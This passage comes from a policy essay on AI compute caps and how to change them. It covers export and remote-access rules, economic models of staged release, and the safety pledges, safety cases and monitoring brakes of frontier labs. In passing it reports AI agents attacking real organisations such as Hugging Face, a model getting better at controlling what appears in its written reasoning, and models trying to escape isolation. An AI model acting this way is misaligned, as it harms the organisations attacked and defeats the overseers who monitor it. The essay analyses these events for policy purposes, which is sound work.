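This threshold is low for an export rule, at less than half of what the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import in a year without a licence, but it is high compared with the proposed ceilings. At the speed MIRI assumes, 758 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, five months to reach the European trigger of 10^25, and more than four years to reach 10^26.

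Chip sellers must obtain evidence that the data centre has checked its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the agency presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. After the sale, an operator that starts giving covered companies capacity above the threshold needs permission, even for chips installed years earlier (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Capacity at several sites counts together if the sites share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

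Several gaps remain:

- Data centres inside the United States. The text covers only foreign ones, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the agency to clarify this.
- Recommender systems. Suppliers need no licence if covered companies use the compute only to rank or suggest products and content, and the supplier reports the arrangement. Officials would have to verify what the chips were doing, which is the hardest part of monitoring.
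- Intermediaries. Suppliers must also consider customers that train or provide models for covered companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But chips already reach places they should not. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that B300s turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.
- Model weights. The agency formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, including its controls on exporting some model weights. The government had never enforced those controls, but a company that cannot rent enough chips now has more reason to steal or copy a finished model.

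The rule also depends on who uses the chips rather than what they train. A British company could rent 100,000 H100s in Malaysia for a dangerous training run without needing a licence under the threshold for covered companies.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The agency had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress did not pass the bill, so WilmerHale questions whether the agency can legally impose every part of the rule.

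Even a successful rule would mainly delay China's progress. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the United States actually stops delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would mean a delay of five or six months. The model does not measure capability. ChinaTalk thinks the capability gap is narrower because Chinese developers can distil American models and learn from others' work. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule consistently.

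### The costs to commerce and privacy

Suppliers now have to investigate companies they never deal with directly. The agency expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, but ChinaTalk notes that the agency is slow to process them. The same package tightened checks on Chinese-designed chips, and ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. Regulators will probably approve most phone chips eventually, but for now a rule about data centres is delaying them.

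The amount of privacy customers lose depends on the type of check. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies count a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Identity checks reveal more, and full inspection of the customer's computing work reveals nearly everything.

Critics of Plan A have called its chip controls a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that the plan makes factories, large buyers and data centres register and accept inspections, much as the United States already does with makers and sellers of drugs such as Xanax. Those rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they have not produced a police state. The writer guesses that Plan A would move AI chips from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th.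 His initial estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted expected a move from the 20th to the 95th.

Household devices are far below the limits. An H100 costs about $40,000, so phones and ordinary laptops don't contain them. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could do in secret. If consumer hardware were on course to double, which at present growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, the plan calls for taxing it or having manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

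This is a good reply for training at today's efficiency. But if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the share of devices needed to match the same model would fall to 0.05–0.1% in two years. That estimate doesn't account for how poorly phones work together. Plan A avoids part of this problem by restricting dangerous algorithms. It would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, which Astral Codex Ten accepts is a real loss of freedom.

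The reply is much weaker once a dangerous model is public. To stop people from running it, a government would have to inspect small companies and university laboratories, and eventually homes if the model could run on a gaming computer. The critics' fear would then be reasonable, and people who care about privacy have reason to prefer inspections of a few hundred large data centres before a dangerous model becomes public.

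## Economic models of gradual release

Even if inspectors could enforce any limit, a government would still have to decide how fast to release a technology that might be harmful. A slow release delays the benefits but leaves less to undo if the technology proves harmful. Economists have built several formal models of this choice, and their recommendations differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover the harm.

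### Waiting for news

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The model also assumes that each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the new technology is safe, even if nobody has adopted it.

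In this model, a planner who wants the most output, net of damage, should let a sector switch when:

N − O > m × λ × k × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(r − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technology, which grow at rates g_N and g_O. The probability that a disaster is coming is m, and the yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming, is λ. The chance that the sector gets stuck is k, the discount rate is r, and D is the yearly damage as a multiple of N. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by the total value the sector would then lose.

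As N grows and m falls, the rule lets in more sectors, starting with the least dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which m starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, half the sectors get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. With these numbers, the rule allows no sector to switch before about year 18, and only 29% have switched by year 30.

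If the growth advantage is 1.8 points instead, adoption should start earlier, around year 9, but take almost 60 years to finish. Faster growth increases the permanent damage that a trapped sector would suffer, and it makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the large future benefits.

The result that faster growth favours slower adoption depends on damage growing with capability. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage constant and find that faster growth favours faster adoption. Growing damage seems right for cyberattacks, since a better model finds more flaws, but less so for homework cheating, since models can already do homework well enough.

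The 40 years should not be read as a forecast, because the initial 20% is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Acemoglu and Lensman chose several other inputs for illustration.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they count only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector. A single tax delays adoption in every sector without changing the order in which they adopt. That is a problem if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as AI-made disinformation might be for a social media company.

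A "regulatory sandbox" can change the order in which sectors adopt a technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's version, sectors with damage below a set level may use the technology freely, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation whenever firms ignore part of the damage.

This is close to a two-tier arrangement, except that it separates uses rather than models. A government could enforce it on hospitals and banks even if anyone could download the model, because those institutions need licences and have a lot to lose, but it would do little to stop a criminal.

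### Freedom up to a hard quota

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models one developer and one regulator. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer may privately learn which as development proceeds. The regulator doesn't know how quickly the developer learns, or whether it learns anything. Development is irreversible. Given the same information, the developer would always want to develop the technology at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm.

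Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best result in the worst case, whatever the developer might learn. The answer is a fixed fee to take part, then complete freedom up to a hard quota. If l is the level of development, the quota is the l that maximises:

[U(l) − U(0)] + V(l)

U is the developer's expected payoff and V is the regulator's, both based on their initial beliefs. The fee equals the developer's expected gain from reaching the quota.

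The regulator can safely leave the developer alone below the quota because the developer is more willing to continue than the regulator is. Suppose the developer stops when its confidence that the technology is safe falls below 60%, while the regulator would stop below 95%. If the developer stops, the regulator would have wanted to stop too. But if the developer continues, the regulator learns only that the developer's confidence is at least 60%.

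A period without harm can make this worse. When the possible harm is rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic, each month without it makes the developer slightly more optimistic, so the developer may continue at a level of confidence that would never satisfy the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a quota the regulator's losses in such cases can be unlimited, and that a constant tax on each further step does not solve the problem. A tax that rises steeply enough would work much like a quota.

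The quota also stops a developer that has excellent private evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this drawback because, in the worst case, no system of taxes can separate well-founded optimism from poorly founded optimism. When the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota, but only in response to its own beliefs. By that standard, officials have reason to raise a limit when they can check the safety case, but not when they have only the developer's assurance.

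The result supports a ceiling more than a trigger. None of the ceilings proposed so far includes the fee, which lets the regulator share in the developer's gains and so accept a higher quota.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) drops the fee and assumes the regulator gains nothing from revenue. It also lets people learn both from use and from the passage of time, since some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a while. Under these assumptions, the policy that does best in the worst case is a cap on the technology's growth in each period, which officials adjust as they learn more. It is also the only policy that does this well and that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Plan A's limit of fourfold yearly growth in chips and robots is a cruder version because its rate is fixed.

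### Learning from use

Joshua Gans objects that people may discover harms only by using the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) uses a model with two periods and a single planner. The technology brings a benefit b per period if everyone uses it. With probability p it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people who use it, so a planner who releases it to nobody learns nothing.

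Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the technology. The best choice is then all or nothing. Ignoring discounting, the planner should release it to everyone if:

(b − pd) + (1 − p)b > 0

The first term is the expected result in the first period, and the second is the benefit of continuing only if the technology proves harmless. The planner may therefore accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is harmless.

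If adoption is irreversible, a partial release can be best:

first-period share = 1/2 + (b − pd)/(2p(d − b))

A planner who thinks the benefit and the expected damage cancel out should release the technology to half the population. An optimistic planner should release it to more people, up to everyone, and a slightly pessimistic one to somewhat less than half. Compared with a world where nobody can learn, irreversibility leads the optimist to release it to fewer people, while the chance to learn leads the mild pessimist to release it to more.

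Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", and which assumption is better depends on the harm. OpenAI learned how well Astra could break into software by testing it before release, but no laboratory test could have shown how millions of students would change their study habits. Testing before release therefore makes most sense for dangerous abilities, and early limited use for social effects, although the case for testing is less certain because current tests are weak.

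In later work, Gans finds that in many scenarios, holding developers liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance. In reply to such proposals, Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that a company can lose only what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter it from risking a catastrophe that costs far more.

### A two-period example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool used by everyone produces a net benefit of 10 a year if it is harmless and a net loss of 90 a year if it is harmful. If there is a 20% chance that it is harmful, the expected value of a year of full use is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so a regulator that cannot learn more should keep the tool off the market.

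Now suppose the regulator can release it to 20% of users for a year. If the tool is harmful, this pilot has an 80% chance of revealing it. The regulator stops everything if it finds harm and otherwise releases the tool to everyone in the second year:

- First year, with 20% of users: 0.2 × (−10) = −2
- Second year, if the tool is harmless: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- Second year, if it is harmful and the pilot missed it: 0.2 × 0.2 × (−90) = −3.6

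The total is 2.4, so the pilot is worth running. Releasing the tool to everyone at once would give −10 in the first year and 8 in the second, for a total of −2, assuming that a year of full use always reveals any harm.

If the harm is irreversible, the pilot's users keep using the tool even after the regulator finds that it is harmful. This subtracts another 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 90 = 2.88 from the total, leaving −0.48, so the regulator should release nothing rather than run this pilot. A pilot half the size would still be worth 1.96 if it detected harm equally well, so irreversibility favours the smallest pilot that can detect the harm.

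For the pilot to be worthwhile, it must also detect harm more than 67% of the time in the reversible case and more than 83% in the irreversible one. If it detected harm only 20% of the time, as Gans's assumption implies for a pilot of this size, a first year with no detected harm would not justify expanding. If a year of laboratory tests detected harm 80% of the time without any release, waiting would be worth 4.4, more than the pilot in either case.

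Suppose instead that officials can withdraw the tool from their own users, but another 30% of the population run copies that nobody can stop in either year. The pilot's total falls to −4.92. If the copies leaked from the pilot, the regulator should have released nothing. If another developer published them regardless of the pilot, the total without a pilot would be −6. The pilot is then still worth running, since it improves the total by 1.08 by showing whether the remaining 70% should have the tool.

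| Situation | Release to everyone at once | Pilot first | Release nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can withdraw the tool | −2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Released copies stay in use | −20 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Any release leaks copies to another 30% | −7.4 | −4.92 | 0 |
| 30% run outside copies regardless | −7.4 | −4.92 | −6 |

The last row assumes the regulator learns nothing from the outside users. If it could watch them and learn as much as it would from a pilot, it could skip the pilot and lose only 2.92. Observing the unregulated tier is worth 2 in this example, most of what the pilot was worth when everything could be withdrawn.

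### Rising capability and unseen use

In all of these models, harmfulness is mainly a fixed fact that people gradually discover, so a year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. But AI developers keep replacing the technology, so a year without a disaster from GPT-5.6 Sol is only weak evidence that the more capable Astra is safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman let capability grow while adoption is delayed, but in their model a technology does no damage until a sector adopts it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were still being tested by their developer. Gans holds the benefit and damage per user constant. Koh and Sanguanmoo measure development and deployment on a single scale, so their quota can't represent a policy like Plan A's, which nearly freezes capability while use expands.

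The regulator in these models can also always see how far the developer has gone and make it stop. If there are many developers and the regulator can't see some of them, a quota that adjusts to the regulator's beliefs could move in the wrong direction. Officials will become less cautious if they collect evidence only from the capped tier and the models there behave well, regardless of how downloaded models are behaving.

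*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds an adversary and gives a different reason for releasing in stages. An AI company can offer a new model to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind, or release it to both at once. The benefit of giving defenders the model first depends on the gap between the two generations rather than on how capable the new model is. This matches the argument for restricting Mythos.

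### Rival states

Gans acknowledges that he considers a single planner. In reality, each country can learn from its neighbours' experience, so each has a reason to let the others go first, and the world may learn too little. Rivalry gives countries a reason to move sooner, since one that waits may fall behind.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models the rivalry between a leading country and a follower that agree to pause. Each can advance secretly, and monitoring is expensive. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to catch up. This is a form of the overhang problem.

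In his example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of compute growth, it would need only 5.7 months. Monitoring becomes too expensive in month 19, when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 32, but if the cost doubles, the countries cannot sustain a pause.

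These figures are illustrative and partly based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Li Gan assumes rather than measures what each country has to gain. But Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, and in his example it ends after a little over 30, even with monitoring at half the cost.

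## Raising, lowering and ending a cap

To change a cap, a government needs a new law, an agency's order or another country's consent, whereas a regulator in an economic model can adjust the cap whenever its beliefs change. The companies under the cap will also be asking the government to raise it. Training runs grow so quickly that the method of changing a cap matters almost as much as its initial level.

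### The purpose decides the direction

A trigger meant to catch only the frontier has to rise. Suppose legislators want it to cover developers whose training runs are at least a tenth as large as the biggest one. If the biggest run uses F FLOP and grows by a factor of a each year, the trigger after t years should be:

trigger = (F × a^t) / 10

With F at 5×10^26 and a at 5, the trigger starts at 5×10^25 and has to rise to 1.25×10^27 after two years. If legislators did not raise it, it would by then cover developers with as little as 1/250 of the leader's compute.

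A ceiling meant to bar a dangerous ability has to fall over time, because the ability stays just as dangerous while the compute needed to get it shrinks. By the catch-up formula, a ceiling that starts at C should fall to C / g^t after t years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two. Governments could hardly enforce a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, because a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can do that much computation in about a week. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the ceiling would take about four years to fall that far.

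The two lines in this example differ by a factor of 50 at the start and by a factor of 125,000 two years later. A legislature that wants both effects therefore needs two numbers that move in opposite directions, and no law in force has them.

### Six ways to move a line

| Method | Who decides | On what evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Whoever writes the rule, years in advance | Forecasts of growth | The forecast is wrong, or the next government drops the schedule |
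| Index tied to the frontier | Officials who measure the frontier and apply a formula | The largest training runs or the best published models | The line rises however dangerous the newly freed models are |
| Lowering as efficiency improves | A regulator or treaty body | Estimates of yearly efficiency gains | The estimates vary widely, and the line eventually reaches ordinary users |
| New tiers above the old | Legislators or a regulator | Experience with the existing tier | Small models stay under the lightest rules even if they become dangerous |
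| Release on an accepted safety case | A regulator, or the developer's own reviewers | The developer's argument and test results | Reviewers accept a persuasive but wrong argument |
| Automatic brake | Whoever wrote the test, before anyone needed it | A test result or an alarm | The test misses the danger, or false alarms lead people to switch it off |

A government can combine these, for example by indexing a reporting trigger to the frontier and allowing larger runs only with an accepted safety case.

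### The European and Californian procedures

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, a rule it issues under a power the Act gives it. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Issuing a delegated act is much faster than passing a new law, but as of late July 2026 the Commission had not used this power to change the threshold, which was still 10^25.

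Article 51 gives "algorithmic improvements or increased efficiency of hardware" as examples of developments the Commission should consider. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but better hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers then exceed it.

California's procedure is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can't change the definitions itself, so legislators would have to pass a bill.

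On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI backed both bills. The same day, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules that are based on capability and "can evolve as the technology does". That wording leaves open who would change the rules and whether they would become stricter or looser.

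Neither the European nor the Californian procedure for changing a threshold expressly requires officials to assess what harm models between the old and new thresholds could cause. American law once required such an assessment for computers.

### Computer export limits, 1993 to 2002

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as China, Russia and India. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, counts seven revisions since 1993 that together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in eight years, doubling it about every ten months on average.

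For civilian buyers in China, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, 28,000 in August 2000 and 190,000 in January 2002. The White House usually attributed the increases to rapid technological change, which was a real problem. Engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters, so a buyer who was refused a fast computer could build an even faster system from them. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS using parts that anyone could buy.

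Officials and staff inside the government disagreed about how much clusters mattered. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that a cluster was harder to run than to build. In an October 2001 analysis, the Defense Department concluded that a cluster could not do everything a single powerful machine could, but the State Department thought clustering had made the limits unworkable.

A 1997 law was supposed to settle such questions before each increase. It required the President to report whether foreign companies sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses those computers might have, and how those uses would affect American security.

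The report on the 2002 rise addressed only the question about availability, and did so badly. It named ten companies that would be selling suitable machines by early 2002. When GAO asked them in May, only one, Unisys, was making any. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. The Commerce Department had not done a formal study because industry "had made its case informally". A trade group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had requested the rise.

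GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 rise in the computer export threshold was based on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that the export of fast computers could no longer be controlled.

The rises may have been right despite the poor paperwork. A limit far below what a buyer can easily assemble does little except burden exporters, and the fast machines did eventually arrive. But the government never worked out what it was giving up. Simulating a particular weapon doesn't take more computation just because office computers get faster. Officials should have left a limit meant to deny that ability unchanged for as long as they could enforce it, and said openly when they gave up on it. Instead, they raised it as though its purpose were to spare ordinary trade.

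They also kept the wrong unit, MTOPS. By 2000, government and industry experts had told GAO that it was outdated, partly because it took no account of clusters. An advisory committee examined three alternatives, but none solved that problem. Two years later, the President more than doubled the limit, still in MTOPS. Regulators could make the same mistake if they keep revising a cap on training compute after inference and linked agents have become more important.

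### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set the increases in advance to avoid this kind of repeated bargaining. As published, the rule (BIS, 2025) divided the world into three groups. Eighteen partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could buy American AI chips fairly freely. China and other countries under an arms embargo would normally be refused. Everyone else got allowances, measured in the TPP units described earlier.

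| Allowance | TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One approved data-centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, early 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| The same company, throughout 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in one country together, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |

The company allowance rises eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, a company that used its whole allowance would fall behind even while adding chips every quarter. By early 2027, its compute relative to the largest runs would be about a third of what it was two years before. This may have been intended, since the schedule would have allowed ordinary use to grow in these countries while keeping frontier training among the partners.

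Two other parts of the rule worked as indexes. Some companies from partner countries could place no more than 7% of their total AI computing power in any one country outside the partner group. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Brazil. If its total grew to three million, the limit for Brazil would have risen to 210,000 without requiring an amendment to the rule or any improvement in Brazil's security.

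The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If someone released an open-weight model that would take 4×10^26 FLOP to match, closed models trained with less than that would become exempt. This is sensible, because controlling a model's export achieves little when people can download an equally capable one. But it also lets the developer least cautious about releasing weights set the threshold for everyone else.

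These provisions were never applied, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD expected the limits to push some countries towards Chinese technology. The European Commission complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status.

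The text then remained in the regulations for a year and a half. The department told GAO that its announcement had only begun the process of rescinding the rule. But the order to stop enforcing it took effect immediately, and GAO found that this order was itself a rule that Congress was entitled to review, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. The department had not sent it to Congress. The new rule on remote access to chips formally ended the old one on 19 November 2026. The Vanguard USA quotes a statement in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced".

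The replacement rule has no schedule and sets a flat threshold of 12 million TPP for remote access. Officials can respond to smuggling by adding countries to the list of those that need licences, as they did with Malaysia and four others. WilmerHale notes that BIS described the rule as written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

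The Diffusion Rule's forecasts were never tested, so we don't know whether they were right. Its history does show that a schedule has little effect unless the government wants to keep it. Officials can also loosen a limit without changing any number. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the agency's presumption that it would refuse applications to export certain chips to China with case-by-case review.

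### Adding tiers above the old ones

A government that finds its threshold too low for frontier AI can keep light duties at that threshold and apply heavier ones at a higher threshold, instead of raising the original.

The Commerce Department drafted something like this for chip exports in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a buyer of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had quick approval. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business and let American officials inspect the site. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed security assurances between governments and an investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. The department withdrew the draft in March. The investment condition might have doubled the cost for foreign buyers, and it had no obvious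 connection to safety.

For models, a state could keep requiring reports at 10^26 FLOP, and also require audits at 10^27 and approved safety cases at 10^28. If the largest training run now uses 5×10^26 FLOP and that figure grows fivefold a year, a developer would reach the audit threshold in about five months and the safety-case threshold in about 22. The state would therefore have time to hire people who can judge a safety case before the first one arrives.

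Adding new tiers is politically easier than lowering the line because new tiers affect only the largest companies, which are few and rich. For the same reason, new tiers do nothing about a small model that has become dangerous.

### Lowering a line that people already depend on

Raising a limit is simple because the people it releases have no reason to object. The 28,000 MTOPS limit of August 2000, for example, took effect immediately. When officials tighten a rule, they usually have to give people time to adjust. The remote-access rule gave suppliers 30 days to finish shipments already on their way, and gave data centres already serving the restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence.

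Giving advance notice of a lower ceiling weakens it in two ways. Developers can rush to finish runs that will soon be illegal, and efficiency keeps improving during the notice period. Suppose a treaty body decides that 10^23 FLOP is the right ceiling today and gives six months' notice. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it will improve about 3.2-fold before the ceiling takes effect, so the body should announce a ceiling of about 3×10^22 instead. Most officials would be reluctant to defend a limit three times stricter than the evidence supports on the day they announce it.

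It would help if a treaty lowered the ceiling by a fixed factor every quarter unless its members agreed to stop. For the ceiling to fall tenfold a year, that factor would be about 1.8. Under MIRI's draft, the thresholds stay the same unless its technical body acts to change them, and either the United States or China can veto a change. The veto protects each country from a rival that wants to loosen the agreement. It also lets either country keep an old threshold without breaking the agreement, even as better methods make that threshold meaningless.

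The rate of decline would still be a guess, because estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from twofold to sixtyfold. A cap that falls automatically could fall so fast that it bans harmless work, or it could fall far too slowly. Officials could correct the rate by training a reference model to a fixed level of ability each year and measuring the compute used. But they could only test the methods they know about, and a company's secret methods may be much better.

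### Anthropic's pause pledge

Companies can change the limits they set for themselves much more easily than governments can change legal ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may change these policies as they learn more about the risks and improve their tests. That is reasonable, given how little anyone knew when the first policies appeared in 2023. But a company can use the same freedom to loosen a limit simply because it has become expensive.

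Anthropic used to promise in its policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy is built around Risk Reports and published safety plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

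The reasoning behind such a condition is that a pause by one company does not stop the others. If Anthropic halts while less careful rivals continue, a rival still builds the dangerous model, and Anthropic has less influence over what happens next. This argument is serious, but it was already available when Anthropic made the promise.

The new condition removes the pledge to stop in cases where stopping would lose Anthropic its lead. Suppose that adequate safeguards take six months to build and the nearest rival is two months behind. The old pledge would require Anthropic to stop and spend about four months in second place, but the new one would not. If the rival were a year behind, Anthropic would have to stop, but it could do so and keep its lead.

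The change is hard to defend as learning because the evidence was not becoming more reassuring. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. The reason for the change was competition, and a developer that relaxes a limit should be able to say whether it is doing so because of competition or because it has found less danger.

By the end of August, Anthropic had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training, both without needing a pledge to do so. The AI policy publication Transformer had therefore been premature in headlining its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. But both companies acted after their models had attacked real organisations, and the old pledge was supposed to stop development before anything like that happened.

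### OpenAI's safety cases

By contrast, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued on 28 September 2026 that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

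Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a given context of use. An argument that a model is safe for answering students' questions doesn't cover the same model running unattended in a bank, so as deployment grows, the model would need to be reviewed again for each new use.

A safety case is harder to make for training than for deployment. An aircraft maker argues that a finished design is safe, but a model changes throughout training, and the developer is trying to give it abilities it lacked when reviewers approved the run. The case therefore has to rest mostly on the model's surroundings, such as whether it can reach the internet and whether anyone would notice if it tried. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make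 them as rigorous as those in aviation.

By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

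The weak point is that nobody outside OpenAI has to accept the case. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group *may* review these decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Aircraft makers, by contrast, do not certify their own planes alone, which gives passengers some reassurance.

Even honest reviewers would let some bad cases through. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which five are dangerous, and reviewers wrongly accept 10% of the dangerous ones and wrongly reject 20% of the safe ones. On average, they approve 76 safe models and 0.5 dangerous ones, compared with five dangerous ones if they approved everything. If developers can rewrite a rejected case and try again, up to three attempts in all, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent each time, a dangerous model has a 27% chance of approval and the average number approved rises to about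 1.4. A regulator could reduce this by requiring developers to change the model or its safeguards, not just the argument, before they resubmit.

OpenAI has the same competitive problem as Anthropic, so it is asking for rules that would also bind its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, reports that the company wants agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and what a developer would have to do to pass it.

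OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model. This is a good choice because many other safeguards depend on monitoring, and Astra was already better than its predecessor at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning. The company also suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity is easy to measure, but nobody can use it to predict what a model will be able to do, which is the same weakness MIRI found in scaling laws.

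### Brakes

A safety case requires the developer to wait for approval, whereas a brake lets the work continue until a test or an alarm triggers a stop. A brake suits dangers that appear in the middle of a run, when no review is due.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a procedure for pausing suspicious activity, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Software inspects the model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

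These rules are useful because work stops by default when nobody is sure what happened. The July incident lasted three days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only a week later. Under these rules, a similar incident should end within about an hour of the first suspicion. How well this works depends on the monitors detecting something suspicious and on the agents not doing serious harm in the first hour.

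The brake requires monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. False alarms can also cause unnecessary halts. If a system raised 20 serious but false alerts a week and staff cleared 95% of them in time, they would still have to halt something once a week. People who face that every week will be tempted to clear alerts more quickly than they should.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It lifted the hold ten days after announcing it. The evidence may have been good, but OpenAI had not published beforehand what result would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the run had met a standard or the company was unwilling to wait any longer. A government that writes this kind of hold into law should state the conditions for lifting it at the same time as the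 conditions for imposing it.

### Ending a ceiling

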